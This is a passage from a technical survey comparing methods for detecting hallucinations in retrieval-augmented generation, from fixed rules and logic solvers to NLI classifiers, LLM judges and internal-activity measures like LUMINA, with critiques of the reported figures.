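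Most of these are therefore citation errors, and other parts of the evidence may support the statement. They are still faults. Three people looked at 25 claims that had failed the claim-type rule, and for 22 of them, at least two people agreed that the cited evidence was unsuitable.

The number rule also rejected correct claims. If the permitted list had 2400.00 and the model declared 2400.0, the claim failed. GPT-4o-mini's 388 number errors before repair include such format mismatches. Klymenko's rounding rule would accept 2400.0 because the two values are equal.

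In a separate check of the other three gates, three raters judged whether the names and numbers in 25 claims appeared in the evidence. All three accepted four claims that the gates had rejected, mainly over number formats, and all three rejected one that the gates had accepted. That claim mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the permitted list, but the model had left the lists for that claim empty. The gates check only those lists, so they miss anything that a model writes in the sentence but does not declare. Taking numbers directly from the sentence, as Klymenko's code does, would catch some of these omissions.

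Gupta says these five claims account for most of the disagreement between the raters and the gates. But the majority of raters disagreed with the gates on 12 of the 24 claims, including seven besides these five.

### Scores in place of strict matches

Instead of a strict pass or fail, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measure how well each detail in an answer matches the source. Their method picks out names, numbers and noun phrases, finds the most relevant stretch of retrieved context for each and calculates three scores:

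- **Identity:** 1 if either text contains the other, and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how many words they share.
- **Meaning:** the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, from −1 to 1.
- **Number:** how many numbers the texts have in common, divided by how many different numbers they contain between them.

"30 days" has a number score of 1 against the policy's sentence on returns, and "60 days" has a score of 0. The score for "5 days" depends on which sentence the method selects. It is 0 against the sentence on returns, but ½ against "Refunds take 5 to 7 business days", which also contains 7.

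The method computes a weighted sum of the scores. The weights depend on the kind of detail, and for numbers, most of the weight goes to the number score. It adds a bonus if the selected text contains key terms from the question and subtracts a penalty if simple patterns reveal a contradiction.

It then tests whether the match is a coincidence by recalculating the support after each of four changes:

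- removing the strongest piece of evidence;
- standardizing punctuation and capital letters;
- compressing spaces;
- deleting everything except letters and digits.

A detail gets a higher risk score if its support collapses when the strongest evidence is deleted. The whole answer takes the score of its riskiest detail. When the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, removing this test weakened it most. However, the test could penalize a sound answer. The policy gives the 30-day limit only once, so deleting that passage would leave "30 days" without support.

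The formulas would also have trouble catching the answer that invents free shipping. Scoring the phrase "return shipping" alone would not work, because the phrase appears both in that answer and in the sound one, which says that the policy does not cover return shipping.

The meaning score uses embeddings from a neural network, so the method is not purely rule-based. The final step moves further from fixed rules, as the team uses the scores to create training examples in which tags mark poorly supported details, then trains a language model to add the tags itself. All the main published results come from this trained model.

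Its AUROC on RAGTruth was 87.89% when the team trained Llama 2 13B, compared with 84.55% for the best competing method. The AUROC was 82.12% with Llama 2 7B and 81.73% with Qwen2.5 7B. The choice of model matters, and 87.89% doesn't measure how well the formulas would work alone.

### Rules compared with language models

Gupta also asked GPT-4o which of two explanations was more useful, one that had been through the gates or an ungrounded one that had not. GPT-4o judged 150 pairs in both orders. It chose the explanation shown first in 83% of the 300 comparisons, and its choice changed with the order in 66% of the pairs. These figures imply that when its choice changed, it nearly always picked whichever explanation was shown first. In the pairs where its choice stayed the same, it mostly preferred the ungrounded explanation.

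Gupta calls this the strongest argument for fixed rules, but the judge was not given the evidence, so it could not have checked faithfulness. The result better supports trying both orders when using a language model to compare answers.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared rules and a judge on the same requirement in *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings*. Their investment firm uses a language model to write short narratives about healthcare companies from supplied data. They checked 300 narratives with six rules, including that each number must come from the data and that the text must avoid forecasting words. All 6,252 numbers matched the data because the model copies them exactly.

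The only failures were 79 narratives that said "scientific and regulatory event data is unavailable". The data had no category called "regulatory", so the word broke a rule against naming categories that were not supplied. GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, flagged only 14 of the 79 and none of the 220 other narratives it judged. The failure rate would be 4.7% by the judge's count, compared with 26% by the rule.

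It is debatable whether the word matters, since the firm's scientific data include regulatory records and a reader might accept the phrase. But the rule treated all narratives containing the phrase alike, while the judge flagged some and passed others. Rules can also have gaps. The list of forecasting words left out five terms that the prompt banned, including "outlook", although a later search found none of them in the narratives.

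*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checks prevent serious errors. Six AI agents read synthetic hospital records in German and wrote summaries of findings, drafts for cancer case meetings and updates on follow-up care. The researchers prepared 48 cases and made a second version of 43 of them by adding misleading information, such as an outside letter naming the wrong side of a collapsed lung. Every agent worked through all 91 versions under each of three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 runs.

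The basic setup checked only things like permissions and whether the records belonged to the right patient. Another setup added 11 rules, including checks that each cited source existed and was current. The strictest setup also had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, review actions that passed the rules. An agent could revise a blocked action twice. A serious error was one that could immediately affect a patient's care.

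| Safeguards | Runs with a serious error | Blocked actions | Justified blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 19.4% | – | – |
| Basic checks and rules | 16.7% | 196 | 71 (36%) |
| Basic checks, rules and language model | 13.2% | 595 | 191 (32%) |

The rules alone lowered the rate of serious errors by 2.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5. Adding the language model lowered the rate by another 3.5 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.3. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did no better as the checker in tests with two of the agents.

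About two thirds of the blocks were false alarms. Under the rules alone, 63 of the 125 false alarms came from a default that rejected any status claim that no rule covered. Precision also depended on the agent. Only 4 of the 35 blocks on Claude Sonnet 5.5 were justified, partly because it made the fewest serious errors in the basic setup. Agents could revise their work after a block, so the false alarms did not noticeably reduce the share of tasks completed correctly, but in a hospital each one would take time.

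The study doesn't report what share of attempted errors the safeguards caught. A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 runs with a justified block, sometimes because the agent deleted only the part that the block mentioned. Even with the rules and the language model combined, 17.4% of runs with misleading information ended in a serious error.

Across all the setups, 58% of the serious errors in written statements about the misleading cases cited the altered document. A fixed rule can confirm that a cited document exists and is current, but not that its contents are correct.

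### Translating a policy into logic

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a more ambitious kind of check that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells as Automated Reasoning checks. Before the system answers any questions, a language model translates a company's policy into variables and logical rules, which people can review and correct.

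When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the same variables. A program called a solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. By default all three must. It then compares the conclusion with the policy and returns a verdict:

- **Valid:** the conclusion must be true.
- **Invalid:** the conclusion contradicts the policy or the premises.
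- **Satisfiable:** the conclusion could be true or false.

Other verdicts cover premises that contradict the policy, ambiguous translations and text that the models cannot translate.

Suppose the system translates the shop's policy as "if an order is at most 30 days old, the customer may return it". The 5-day answer implies that a customer cannot return a ten-day-old order, so it is Invalid. The 60-day answer is only Satisfiable, because this rule does not cover orders older than 30 days. It would be Invalid if the rule used "only if". Free return shipping would have no matching variable, so the system could not translate it. None of the three answers would count as Valid, which is an improvement on the simpler rules.

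The solver can also combine several rules. In the paper's example, a visitor aged 66 or older has $35.40 and asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season. The chatbot says no. The policy includes a seasonal price, a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and credits that visitors can buy at $0.60 for each dollar of value. The visitor can get in for $35.34 by using $15 of credits. The solver finds this case and returns Satisfiable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly judged the chatbot's answer valid.

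The published accuracy figures come from Amazon's own tests. Its team altered an existing set of questions about policy documents, for example by removing conditions from correct answers or reversing their claims. It tested 563 answers three times each, using translated policies that nobody had reviewed. The altered data are not public, and the team acknowledges that artificial errors may differ from those that models make naturally.

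The paper counts Valid verdicts as positive. The table below uses the paper's counts but treats every verdict other than Valid as a flag, as in the rest of this comparison. The detectors RefChecker and MiniCheck use language models to compare an answer's claims with a source.

| Method | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 98.2% | 85.1% |
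| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 95.2% | 72.0% |
| LLM judge, three votes that must all agree | 94.6% | 67.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 78.9% | 13.7% |
| RefChecker | 75.4% | 24.0% |
| MiniCheck | 65.1% | 15.6% |

The logic-based method let through only 10 of 558 faulty answers, but it held back 962 of 1,131 sound ones. With a single translation, its results were close to the LLM judge's. Much of its strictness therefore comes from requiring three translations to agree. An and colleagues argue that this strictness suits regulated businesses, which can revise a held-back answer or pass it to a person.

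The headline result in Amazon's paper is 99.4% "soundness", the share of all verdicts that are not wrongful approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. Ordinary accuracy was 42.4%. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), but in the paper's test the system recognized only 14.9% of correct responses as Valid.

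Unlike the solver, the translation step does not follow fixed rules. *FOL-Proof* (2026) warns that a faulty translation can lead a solver to the wrong verdict, and proposes testing each translation against reference formulas that fixed code derives from the sentence's structure. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) measured how often small models correctly translate statements from a logic benchmark. Qwen2.5 7B produced an equivalent formula on the first try in 15.6% of cases. After special training, it did so in 44.1% of cases, and at least one of ten attempts was right in 55.2%. Amazon's product uses larger models, so its error rate may be lower.

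Human review can correct some of these mistakes. An and colleagues had people revise an automatic translation of Ryanair's refund policy. The policy says that passengers who do not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but it lists exceptions in a later section. The automatic translation had treated the general rule as absolute. On 62 test statements, review raised the share of correct answers recognized as Valid from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrongful approvals from two to none. Reviewing this one policy took several hours, and the reviewers had used some of the test statements while making their corrections.

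## Comparing the answer with the sources using language models

Fixed rules miss the free-shipping answer because they cannot compare meanings, so most hallucination detectors use a language model to compare the answer with the sources. Some are classifiers with around 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and can check hundreds of answers a second. Others are large general-purpose models like the ones that write the answers.

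### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. To check an answer, a detector pairs each sentence with each retrieved passage and gives the pairs to a small model trained for NLI. The model returns either a probability for each of the three labels or a single support score from 0 to 1. The detector can then flag any sentence whose best score across the passages is below a threshold.

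With the returns policy as the premise, the model should label "You have 30 days to return an order" as entailed, "You have 60 days" as contradicted, and "return shipping is free" as neither.

NLI detectors typically go wrong by rejecting a sound sentence whose evidence is spread over several passages. Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, give the example of the hypothesis "Capital of CountryA is CityA". It scored 0.030 against "CityA is a capital city" and 0.117 against "CityA is a city of CountryA". With both sentences in one premise, the score rose to 0.632. (Even together they do not prove the hypothesis, since CityA could be the capital of a province, so the higher score is a little generous.)

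A single support score also doesn't distinguish contradiction from irrelevance. With the premise "I am a dog", the contradictory hypothesis "I am a cat" scored 0.023 and the irrelevant hypothesis "You are a cat" scored 0.022. If a detector averages its scores over all the passages, a few irrelevant passages can make a sound answer look unsupported.

### Gathering evidence from several passages

Yang and Huang try to fix both problems by grouping related text before the NLI model reads it. Their method works as follows:

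1. Split the documents into chunks of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an embedding for each chunk.
2. Link every two chunks whose embeddings are no further apart than the average pair.
3. Find the shortest path through the links between every two chunks, and count how many paths use each link.
4. Starting with the busiest link, merge the chunks that each link joins, as long as the merged group stays within 1,024 tokens.
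5. Have the NLI model score each group as a premise, with a hypothesis that combines the question and the answer.
6. Average the scores, giving more weight to groups that are more relevant to the answer, and flag the answer if the result is 0.4 or less.

A busy link tends to connect two clusters of similar text, and each cluster often contains one half of a piece of reasoning. One test question asks what football position the manager of the club Tianjin Quanjian used to hold, and the right answer is "Captain". No single passage identifies Fabio Cannavaro as both the manager and a former captain, so the best score from any one passage was 0.115, compared with 0.842 after the merge.

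The main test uses 72,391 examples built from HotPotQA, a public set of questions that need facts from two documents. The wrong answers are prompted hallucinations written by DeepSeek-V3. It was told to match the short style of the right answers, which makes length less of a clue than in HaluEval. Each question is paired at random with a right or wrong answer, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Accuracy | Time per answer |
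|---|---|---|
| HHEM, a small support-scoring model | 52.9% | 25 ms |
| Grouping with HHEM | 82.4% | 85 ms |
| MiniCheck, a larger NLI model | 80.6% | 165 ms |
| Grouping with MiniCheck | 85.6% | 165 ms |
| TrueTeacher, an NLI model with 11 billion parameters | 84.8% | 280 ms |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 81.2% | 520 ms |

Grouping improved HHEM from barely better than guessing to on par with GPT-4o. Removing only the grouping step lowered accuracy on the hardest questions from 82.7% to 63.1%. Stronger NLI models gained much less from grouping, and TrueTeacher did slightly worse with it.

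Some of the paper's other claims are weaker. It says the method beats every rival under a billion parameters by more than 30 points, but Qwen3 0.6B, a small reasoning model, scores 67.4% in the paper's own results, which makes the lead 15 points. The identical times reported for MiniCheck with and without grouping are also hard to believe, since grouping adds several steps. The paper gives no download link for the test set.

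On the public RAGTruth dataset, the version with HHEM had an F1 of 85.8% for question answering and 73.7% for summarization. Its F1 for data-to-text writing was only 41.0%, perhaps because embeddings capture little about the entries in a table. The paper's overall F1 of 72.2% looks too high. More than half of RAGTruth's hallucinated answers are data-to-text, and the method caught 42.4% of those, so its overall recall cannot be the 69.0% the paper reports.

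### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the retrieved context, the question, the answer and grading instructions. It returns a verdict, often with reasons. It needs no special training, and because it reads all the passages together, it can combine evidence from several of them.

How strict a judge is depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, and older judges often flagged far too much. In results collected by Kovács and Recski (2025) in *LettuceDetect*, a GPT-4 Turbo judge had 100% recall and 64.3% precision on RAGTruth's data-to-text answers. Yang and Huang list the same figures for Provenance, a small NLI detector. The most likely explanation is that both systems flagged every answer.

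Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested newer judges on four collections of summaries with human labels. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries flagged and the share of sound summaries passed. Guessing would score 50%. The best judge, GPT-4o, averaged 77.4%. Changing only the grading prompt raised Qwen2.5 72B's average from 67.4% to 75.3%.

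### Giving the judge labelled examples

The same team, most of whom work or have worked for the search company Vectara, built FaithJudge to make judges more accurate. Before grading an answer, the judge receives other models' answers based on the same source. Each comes with the spans that people marked as hallucinated, the relevant parts of the source and a label for how serious the error is.

The main test used FaithBench, a public collection of ten models' summaries of 75 articles. Its creators made it hard by choosing articles on which existing detectors disagreed. For each summary, the judge received the other nine summaries of the same article, with their labels, as examples. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with these examples and 68.8% without them, the best result of any judge without examples. With the examples, it caught 322 of 396 faulty summaries and wrongly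 flagged 27 of 203 sound ones.

Those figures exclude 151 summaries with less clear-cut labels. In 84 of them, the added detail was true but absent from the article, which counts as hallucination under the strict reading of faithfulness. FaithJudge flagged only 34 of the 84. When Tamber and colleagues counted all 151 as faulty, its balanced accuracy was 77.6% with examples and 65.2% without. On RAGTruth's question-answering part, adding examples raised balanced accuracy less, from 81.6% to 85.4%.

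Even with examples, judges differ in strictness. Three of them graded the same 511 answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Judge | Answers flagged | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 6% |
| o3-mini | 52 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71 | 14% |

Gemini seems to be a lenient judge in general rather than one that favours its own answers. It flagged few of its own answers, but even fewer of o3-mini's (29).

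FaithJudge needs human-labelled answers based on the same source as the answer it is checking. This suits Vectara, which ranks new models on a fixed set of articles. The online shop could label answers to its most common questions, but it would have no labelled examples for a question that retrieves a new combination of passages. The paper doesn't report a cost per answer, but nine annotated summaries make the prompt long.

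### Splitting an answer into claims

Many detectors first ask a language model to split the answer into atomic claims. An NLI model or an LLM judge then checks each claim against the retrieved context. The answer "You have 30 days to return an order, and return shipping is free" becomes two claims:

| Claim | Evidence in the policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have 30 days to return an order. | "Customers may return orders within 30 days." | Entailed |
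| Return shipping is free. | None | Baseless |

Some detectors report the share of claims with support, which here is one half. Others flag the whole answer because one claim failed.

Splitting the answer into claims can introduce errors. If a claim drops "most" from "most orders qualify for a refund", the detector checks a statement that isn't in the answer. The detector also can't check a claim such as "It lasts 30 days" without knowing what "it" refers to. Yu and colleagues tell their model to keep negations, quantities, dates and expressions of doubt, and they withhold the retrieved context at this stage so that it can't influence the wording of the claims.

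Splitting an answer into claims can raise or lower accuracy. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, it raised the average balanced accuracy of a small version of MiniCheck from 62.5% to 68.8% but lowered that of a version with seven billion parameters from 73.5% to 71.2%. GPT-4o scored 73.0% when it checked lists of claims and up to 77.4% when it judged whole summaries, although the prompts also differed. Splitting more dependably helps a reviewer see which part of the answer failed.

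### Linking each claim to evidence

Yu and colleagues' detector, RT4CHART, checks every claim twice. It first splits the retrieved context into overlapping chunks, normally of 25 sentences, and asks an LLM judge to compare the claim with each one. A contradiction in any chunk outweighs support in others, and support in any chunk outweighs chunks that neither support nor contradict the claim. The judge then checks the claim against the full context, with a pointer to the relevant chunk if there is one. It must quote the sentences that support or contradict the claim.

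The paper illustrates this with a question about a free trial. According to the retrieved context, the trial lasts 14 days, and eligible users may request one seven-day extension. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity. The answer contains five claims, which are checked in chunks of two sentences.

| Claim | Verdict from chunks | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users. | Contradicted | Contradicted |
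| Verification is not required. | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days. | Entailed | Entailed |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension. | Baseless | Entailed |
| The trial includes priority email support. | Baseless | Baseless |

No chunk contains both the eligibility rule and the length of the extension, so only the second check finds support for the fourth claim.

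On the public RAGTruth++ dataset, RT4CHART had an F1 of 77.6%, while the best competing detector, Vectara's HHEM, had 42.4%. But RT4CHART uses GPT-4o mini as its judge, and a single prompt to GPT-4o mini scored 72.7%. Most of the lead over HHEM therefore comes from using an LLM judge. RT4CHART's extra steps help more with finding the exact words at fault, raising F1 from 8.1% to 40.4%.

The second check raised answer-level F1 by 3.6 points on RAGTruth++ but made no difference on the team's own larger, relabelled set of 2,675 answers, which the team promises to release when the paper is accepted. On the relabelled set, RT4CHART scored 84.5% and HHEM scored 72.4%. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a more expensive model, raised F1 to 88.7% on RAGTruth++ but lowered it to 79.5% on the relabelled set. GLM-4.7 caught 99.2% of the faulty answers in that set, but a third of its flags were false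 alarms.

RT4CHART's quoted evidence is less reliable than its verdicts. Among the contradictions it detected correctly, its quotations overlapped with the passages people had marked at an F1 of 54.8%. RT4CHART also tends to miss cases where the source is tentative and the answer is firm, and it can flag sound answers when the retrieved passages conflict. Checking the 2,675 answers cost $27.93, or about one cent each.

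### Rewording claims to test the verdict

*MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam) checks altered versions of each claim in an answer instead of the claim itself. A language model writes several versions with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning. Another model then judges whether the retrieved context supports each version, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". If the claim is sound, the context should support the reworded versions and contradict the opposite ones. Each expected verdict scores 0, each reversed verdict scores 1 and each "not sure" scores 0.5. A claim's score is the average over its versions, and the answer's score is the highest of its claims' scores.

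Here is how the scheme should treat three claims about the returns policy:

| Claim | Same meaning | Opposite meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have 30 days to return an order. | Yes (0) | No (0) | 0 |
| Return shipping is free. | Not sure (0.5) | Not sure (0.5) | 0.5 |
| You have 60 days to return an order. | No (1) | Yes (1) | 1 |

The normal threshold is also 0.5, so a claim that the source does not mention scores exactly at the threshold. The paper says in one place that a score must exceed the threshold to trigger a flag, and in another that it only has to reach it. Under the stricter wording, MetaRAG would not flag the free-shipping answer. Baseless claims are the most common kind of hallucination in RAGTruth, so a lower threshold would be safer.

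The team tested 26 configurations on 67 answers about internal documents at Forvia, a car-parts supplier. The data are private. A language model suggested labels for the answers, and people then labelled 31 of them as hallucinated. The team had edited some answers to balance the numbers with and without hallucinations. In a single run, the best configuration caught all 31 with four false alarms, for an F1 of 93.9%, but it averaged 91.1% over five runs. An average run took 2.3 seconds and 29,000 tokens. Another configuration averaged 94.0% over five runs, but took 7.7 seconds and 76,500 tokens in the main test.

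These scores are high, but the test set is very small, and the team chose its best configurations on the same 67 answers. It did not test any other detector. It also did not ask the verifier about the original claims, which would take much less computation, so the study cannot show whether the altered versions help.

### Training a small evaluator to follow set steps

Large judges are expensive to run on every answer. In *RAG-Zeval*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to do the same work in one pass. They prompt it to split each answer into claims, decide whether the context supports each one, quote the evidence and explain the verdict, all in a set format.

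The paper calls this "rule-guided reasoning". The rules set the steps, but a language model makes every judgment and, unlike a fixed rule, can judge the same claim differently another time.

Training used no human labels. For each of 5,500 questions, the team generated four answers that relied on the source to different degrees. It did this by adjusting how the answering model picked each word:

word score = (1 + α) × (score with the passage) − α × (score without the passage)

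When α is 0, the model answers normally. At −1, the formula no longer includes the passage, so the model answers from memory. At −1.4, the formula steers the model away from the passage. The team assumed that answers with a higher α are more faithful. This will usually be true, but a model can remember the right answer without the passage.

The evaluator was then trained to rank these answers by the share of their claims that the passage supports. Ordinary code scored each attempt. A badly formatted evaluation lost half a point, and a well-formatted one with the wrong ranking got no points. A correct ranking got one point, plus up to half a point for quoting the evidence word for word. Training started with three answers at a time, moved on to four, and took about 20 hours on eight H20 graphics processors.

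The faithfulness test was WikiEval, a public set of 50 questions. Each question has two ChatGPT answers, one written with a Wikipedia page and one without, and the evaluator must pick the more faithful one. RAG-Zeval picked the right answer 99.2% of the time, counting each tie as half correct. The best competing method, which used a model ten times larger, got 96.2%, and Qwen2.5 7B got 93.0% before the training.

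RAG-Zeval's lead over the best rival is one and a half questions out of 50. The test is also easy, since counting shared words gets 90%. It shows that RAG-Zeval can pick the better of two answers, but gives little evidence of how many false alarms it would raise when checking answers one at a time. RAG-Zeval also reads both answers in one prompt, a format in which Gupta's judge favoured whichever came first.

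A second public set of 280 answer pairs tests correctness against a reference answer. On this set, RAG-Zeval's scores correlated with human preferences at 0.501, practically the same as the 0.499 of the best competing method, which used GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 72B, with the same prompt and no training, did slightly better at 0.521.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is what the PlayStation 3 cost at launch, and the reference gives the price. Two answers wrongly state that the text does not mention the price, although the second then gives it correctly. The trained evaluator rejected the false statement in the first answer and accepted it in the second. It still ranked the answers correctly, but it would be risky to rely on it to check a statement such as "The policy does not cover who pays for return shipping".

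### Classifiers that mark unsupported words

LettuceDetect checks the answer token by token, without splitting it into claims. It joins the retrieved context, the question and the answer into one text of up to 4,096 tokens. A model then estimates the probability that each token in the answer is unsupported. The detector marks tokens that score above 0.5 and merges neighbouring marked tokens into spans.

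Kovács and Recski trained it on RAGTruth's human labels. In one example, the source describes a quartile as splitting off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data, and the answer says "highest 75%". The annotators marked those two words, and training adjusts the model to give them a high probability. The underlying model, ModernBERT, is small, with 396 million parameters in the larger version. The table shows answer-level results on RAGTruth's public test set.

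| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| Luna, an earlier classifier | 52.7% | 86.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | 80.4% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| RAG-HAT, a trained Llama 3 8B | 87.3% | 80.8% | 83.9% |

LettuceDetect achieved a span-level F1 of 58.9%, compared with 52.7% for the trained Llama 2. It checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one GPU, and its code and models are free to use.

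A classifier of this kind tends to miss what the annotators of its training data missed. LettuceDetect had a precision of 90.7% but a recall of only 54.5% on the more complete labels that Yu and colleagues produced for RAGTruth answers. In one example, the source says that Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria, but the model's answer calls it "a common route". Neither the original annotators nor LettuceDetect marked this discrepancy.

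The classifier also needs labelled answers for each new language. According to *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), LettuceDetect now covers seven languages. The paper adds Danish and Icelandic by training on hallucinations that a model was prompted to produce.

### Comparing repeated answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks a model's answer against other answers from the same model, without using a source. The method is based on the idea that invented claims tend to vary more from one answer to the next than claims the model has learned. The model answers the same question 20 more times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and each sentence of the original answer is then compared with each new answer.

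The paper describes five ways to make the comparison, including NLI and simple word counts. In one version, a language model answers yes or no to whether the new answer supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and any other reply scores 0.5, and the sentence's risk score is the average:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20

If five of the 20 new answers also include the claim that return shipping is free and 15 do not, the sentence scores 0.75. If all 20 include it, the sentence scores 0 and the method misses the error. The method typically fails in this way, and Sok and colleagues point out that this is likely when the model is confident or its settings allow little randomness. For example, a model trained on text from thousands of online shops that offer free returns might well repeat the claim every time.

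Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, and made the passages public. Human annotators found false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The method detected these sentences better than scores based on the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own words. But GPT-3 wrote the passages without retrieved context, so the test measured how well the method detects false statements, rather than statements that retrieved sources don't support.

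In a RAG system, the new answers come from the same retrieved context, so they reflect the source indirectly. Results vary widely with the setup. Kovács and Recski list a version with 71.9% recall and 49.7% precision on RAGTruth, while the version that Yu and colleagues ran with ten new answers had 16.7% recall and 100% precision on their relabelled set. The method is also slow, because checking a three-sentence answer takes 20 new answers and 60 comparisons, while a plain judge takes one call.

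### Why these methods miss a missing citation

None of the methods above would normally flag the shop's uncited answer, because none of them receives the instruction to cite.

| Method | What it receives |
|---|---|
| NLI | A passage and a sentence from the answer |
| Claim verification | The retrieved context and a claim |
| LettuceDetect | The retrieved context, the question and the answer |
| LLM judge | The retrieved context, the question, the answer and a prompt about faithfulness |
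| SelfCheckGPT | The answer and new answers to the same question |

The problem is clearest with claim splitting. The sound answer and the uncited answer differ only in the words "(Returns policy)", which state no fact about returns. Both therefore produce the same claims: customers have 30 days to return an order, and the policy does not cover who pays for return shipping. A verifier that receives only these claims cannot distinguish the two answers.

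SelfCheckGPT comes slightly closer to detecting a missing citation, because it generates the new answers from a prompt that asks for one. But even if all 20 new answers include a citation, it checks only whether they support the sentence about 30 days, which they do.

An LLM judge is the easiest to extend to checking instruction-following, since an operator can add the instruction to the grading prompt. Tamber and colleagues took a small step in that direction by prompting FaithJudge to also flag invalid replies, such as a summary that fails to summarize the article. They count these replies as hallucinations, so the rates on their leaderboard combine the two kinds of failure.

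## Measuring the answering model's internal activity

If a model tells a customer that "return shipping is free" and the returns policy doesn't say so, the model probably learned from other shops' websites that returns are often free. Several detectors try to catch such claims by measuring how much the model relied on the retrieved context and how much on its memory, meaning what it learned in training. Their designers expect the model's internal activity to differ depending on whether a word comes from memory or from the retrieved context.

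### Layers, attention and hidden states

A language model writes one token at a time. For every token in the prompt and the answer, it computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which represents that token in its context. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B), and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

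Each layer has two main parts, the attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, so the policy can influence the answer only through them. The feed-forward network then works on each token separately. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that these networks store much of what the model learned in training.

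Researchers can also apply the final conversion step to an earlier layer's hidden state to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens.

### How LUMINA measures context and memory

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) assumes that an answer is more likely to be hallucinated if the model relied heavily on memory and little on the context. The assumption applies only when the retrieved passages are relevant, correct and sufficient to answer the question.

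To measure use of the context, LUMINA runs the model over the finished answer twice, once with the retrieved passages and once with passages from an unrelated example. At each token, it compares the two sets of predictions:

context score = Σ P(u)P(v)k(u,v) + Σ Q(u)Q(v)k(u,v) − 2 Σ P(u)Q(v)k(u,v)

P(u) is the probability of token u with the retrieved passages, and Q(u) is its probability with the unrelated ones. The sums cover all pairs of tokens u and v, but in practice LUMINA uses only the 100 most likely tokens. The similarity k(u,v) is 1 for identical tokens and lower for tokens with different embeddings, so a shift to a near-synonym counts for less than a shift to an unrelated word.

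Suppose only two words are possible and their similarity is 0.8. The formula then reduces to 0.4 times the square of the change in probability. If the policy raises the probability of "30" from 0.3 to 0.9, the context score is 0.144. If it raises the probability of "free" only from 0.7 to 0.8, the score is 0.004.

To measure use of memory, LUMINA applies the logit lens at every layer except the last and checks how soon the model settles on its final prediction:

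memory score = Σ l × (1 − min(p_l / p, 1)) ÷ Σ (l / H_l)

Here l is the layer's number, p_l is the probability that layer gives to the model's top choice, and p is the final probability. H_l is the entropy of the layer's predictions, which is higher when the layer spreads its probability over many tokens.

In a four-layer model with a final probability of 0.8 and an entropy of 1 at every layer, the memory score is 0.5 / 6, or 0.08, if the first three layers give the word probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. If they give it probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.4, the score is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75. Yeh and colleagues interpret a late change as the later layers adding remembered knowledge, but it could also reflect inference from the passage.

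LUMINA lowers the memory score if the model did not write its top choice, then combines the two scores:

token's risk = λ × memory score − (1 − λ) × context score

The default λ is 0.5, and the answer's risk is the average risk of its tokens. LUMINA needs no training and takes less than a second for an answer of about 150 tokens.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether the scores behave as measures of context and memory should. The context score was higher with retrieved passages than without them, and higher for summaries than for question answering. The memory score was higher without passages, and higher for data-to-text writing than for summaries. All four differences were statistically significant in all four models tested. These results are consistent with the intended meaning of the scores but do not establish it, because each test used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even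 a tiny difference significant, and other quantities could follow the same pattern.

### HalluRAG, a test built on recent facts

LUMINA's two test collections are RAGTruth and HalluRAG. Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, designed the second to contain questions that a model could not answer from memory. They took Wikipedia sentences whose sources were all dated after 22 February 2024, when the models they tested had already been trained. GPT-4o wrote a question about each sentence and copied out the answer.

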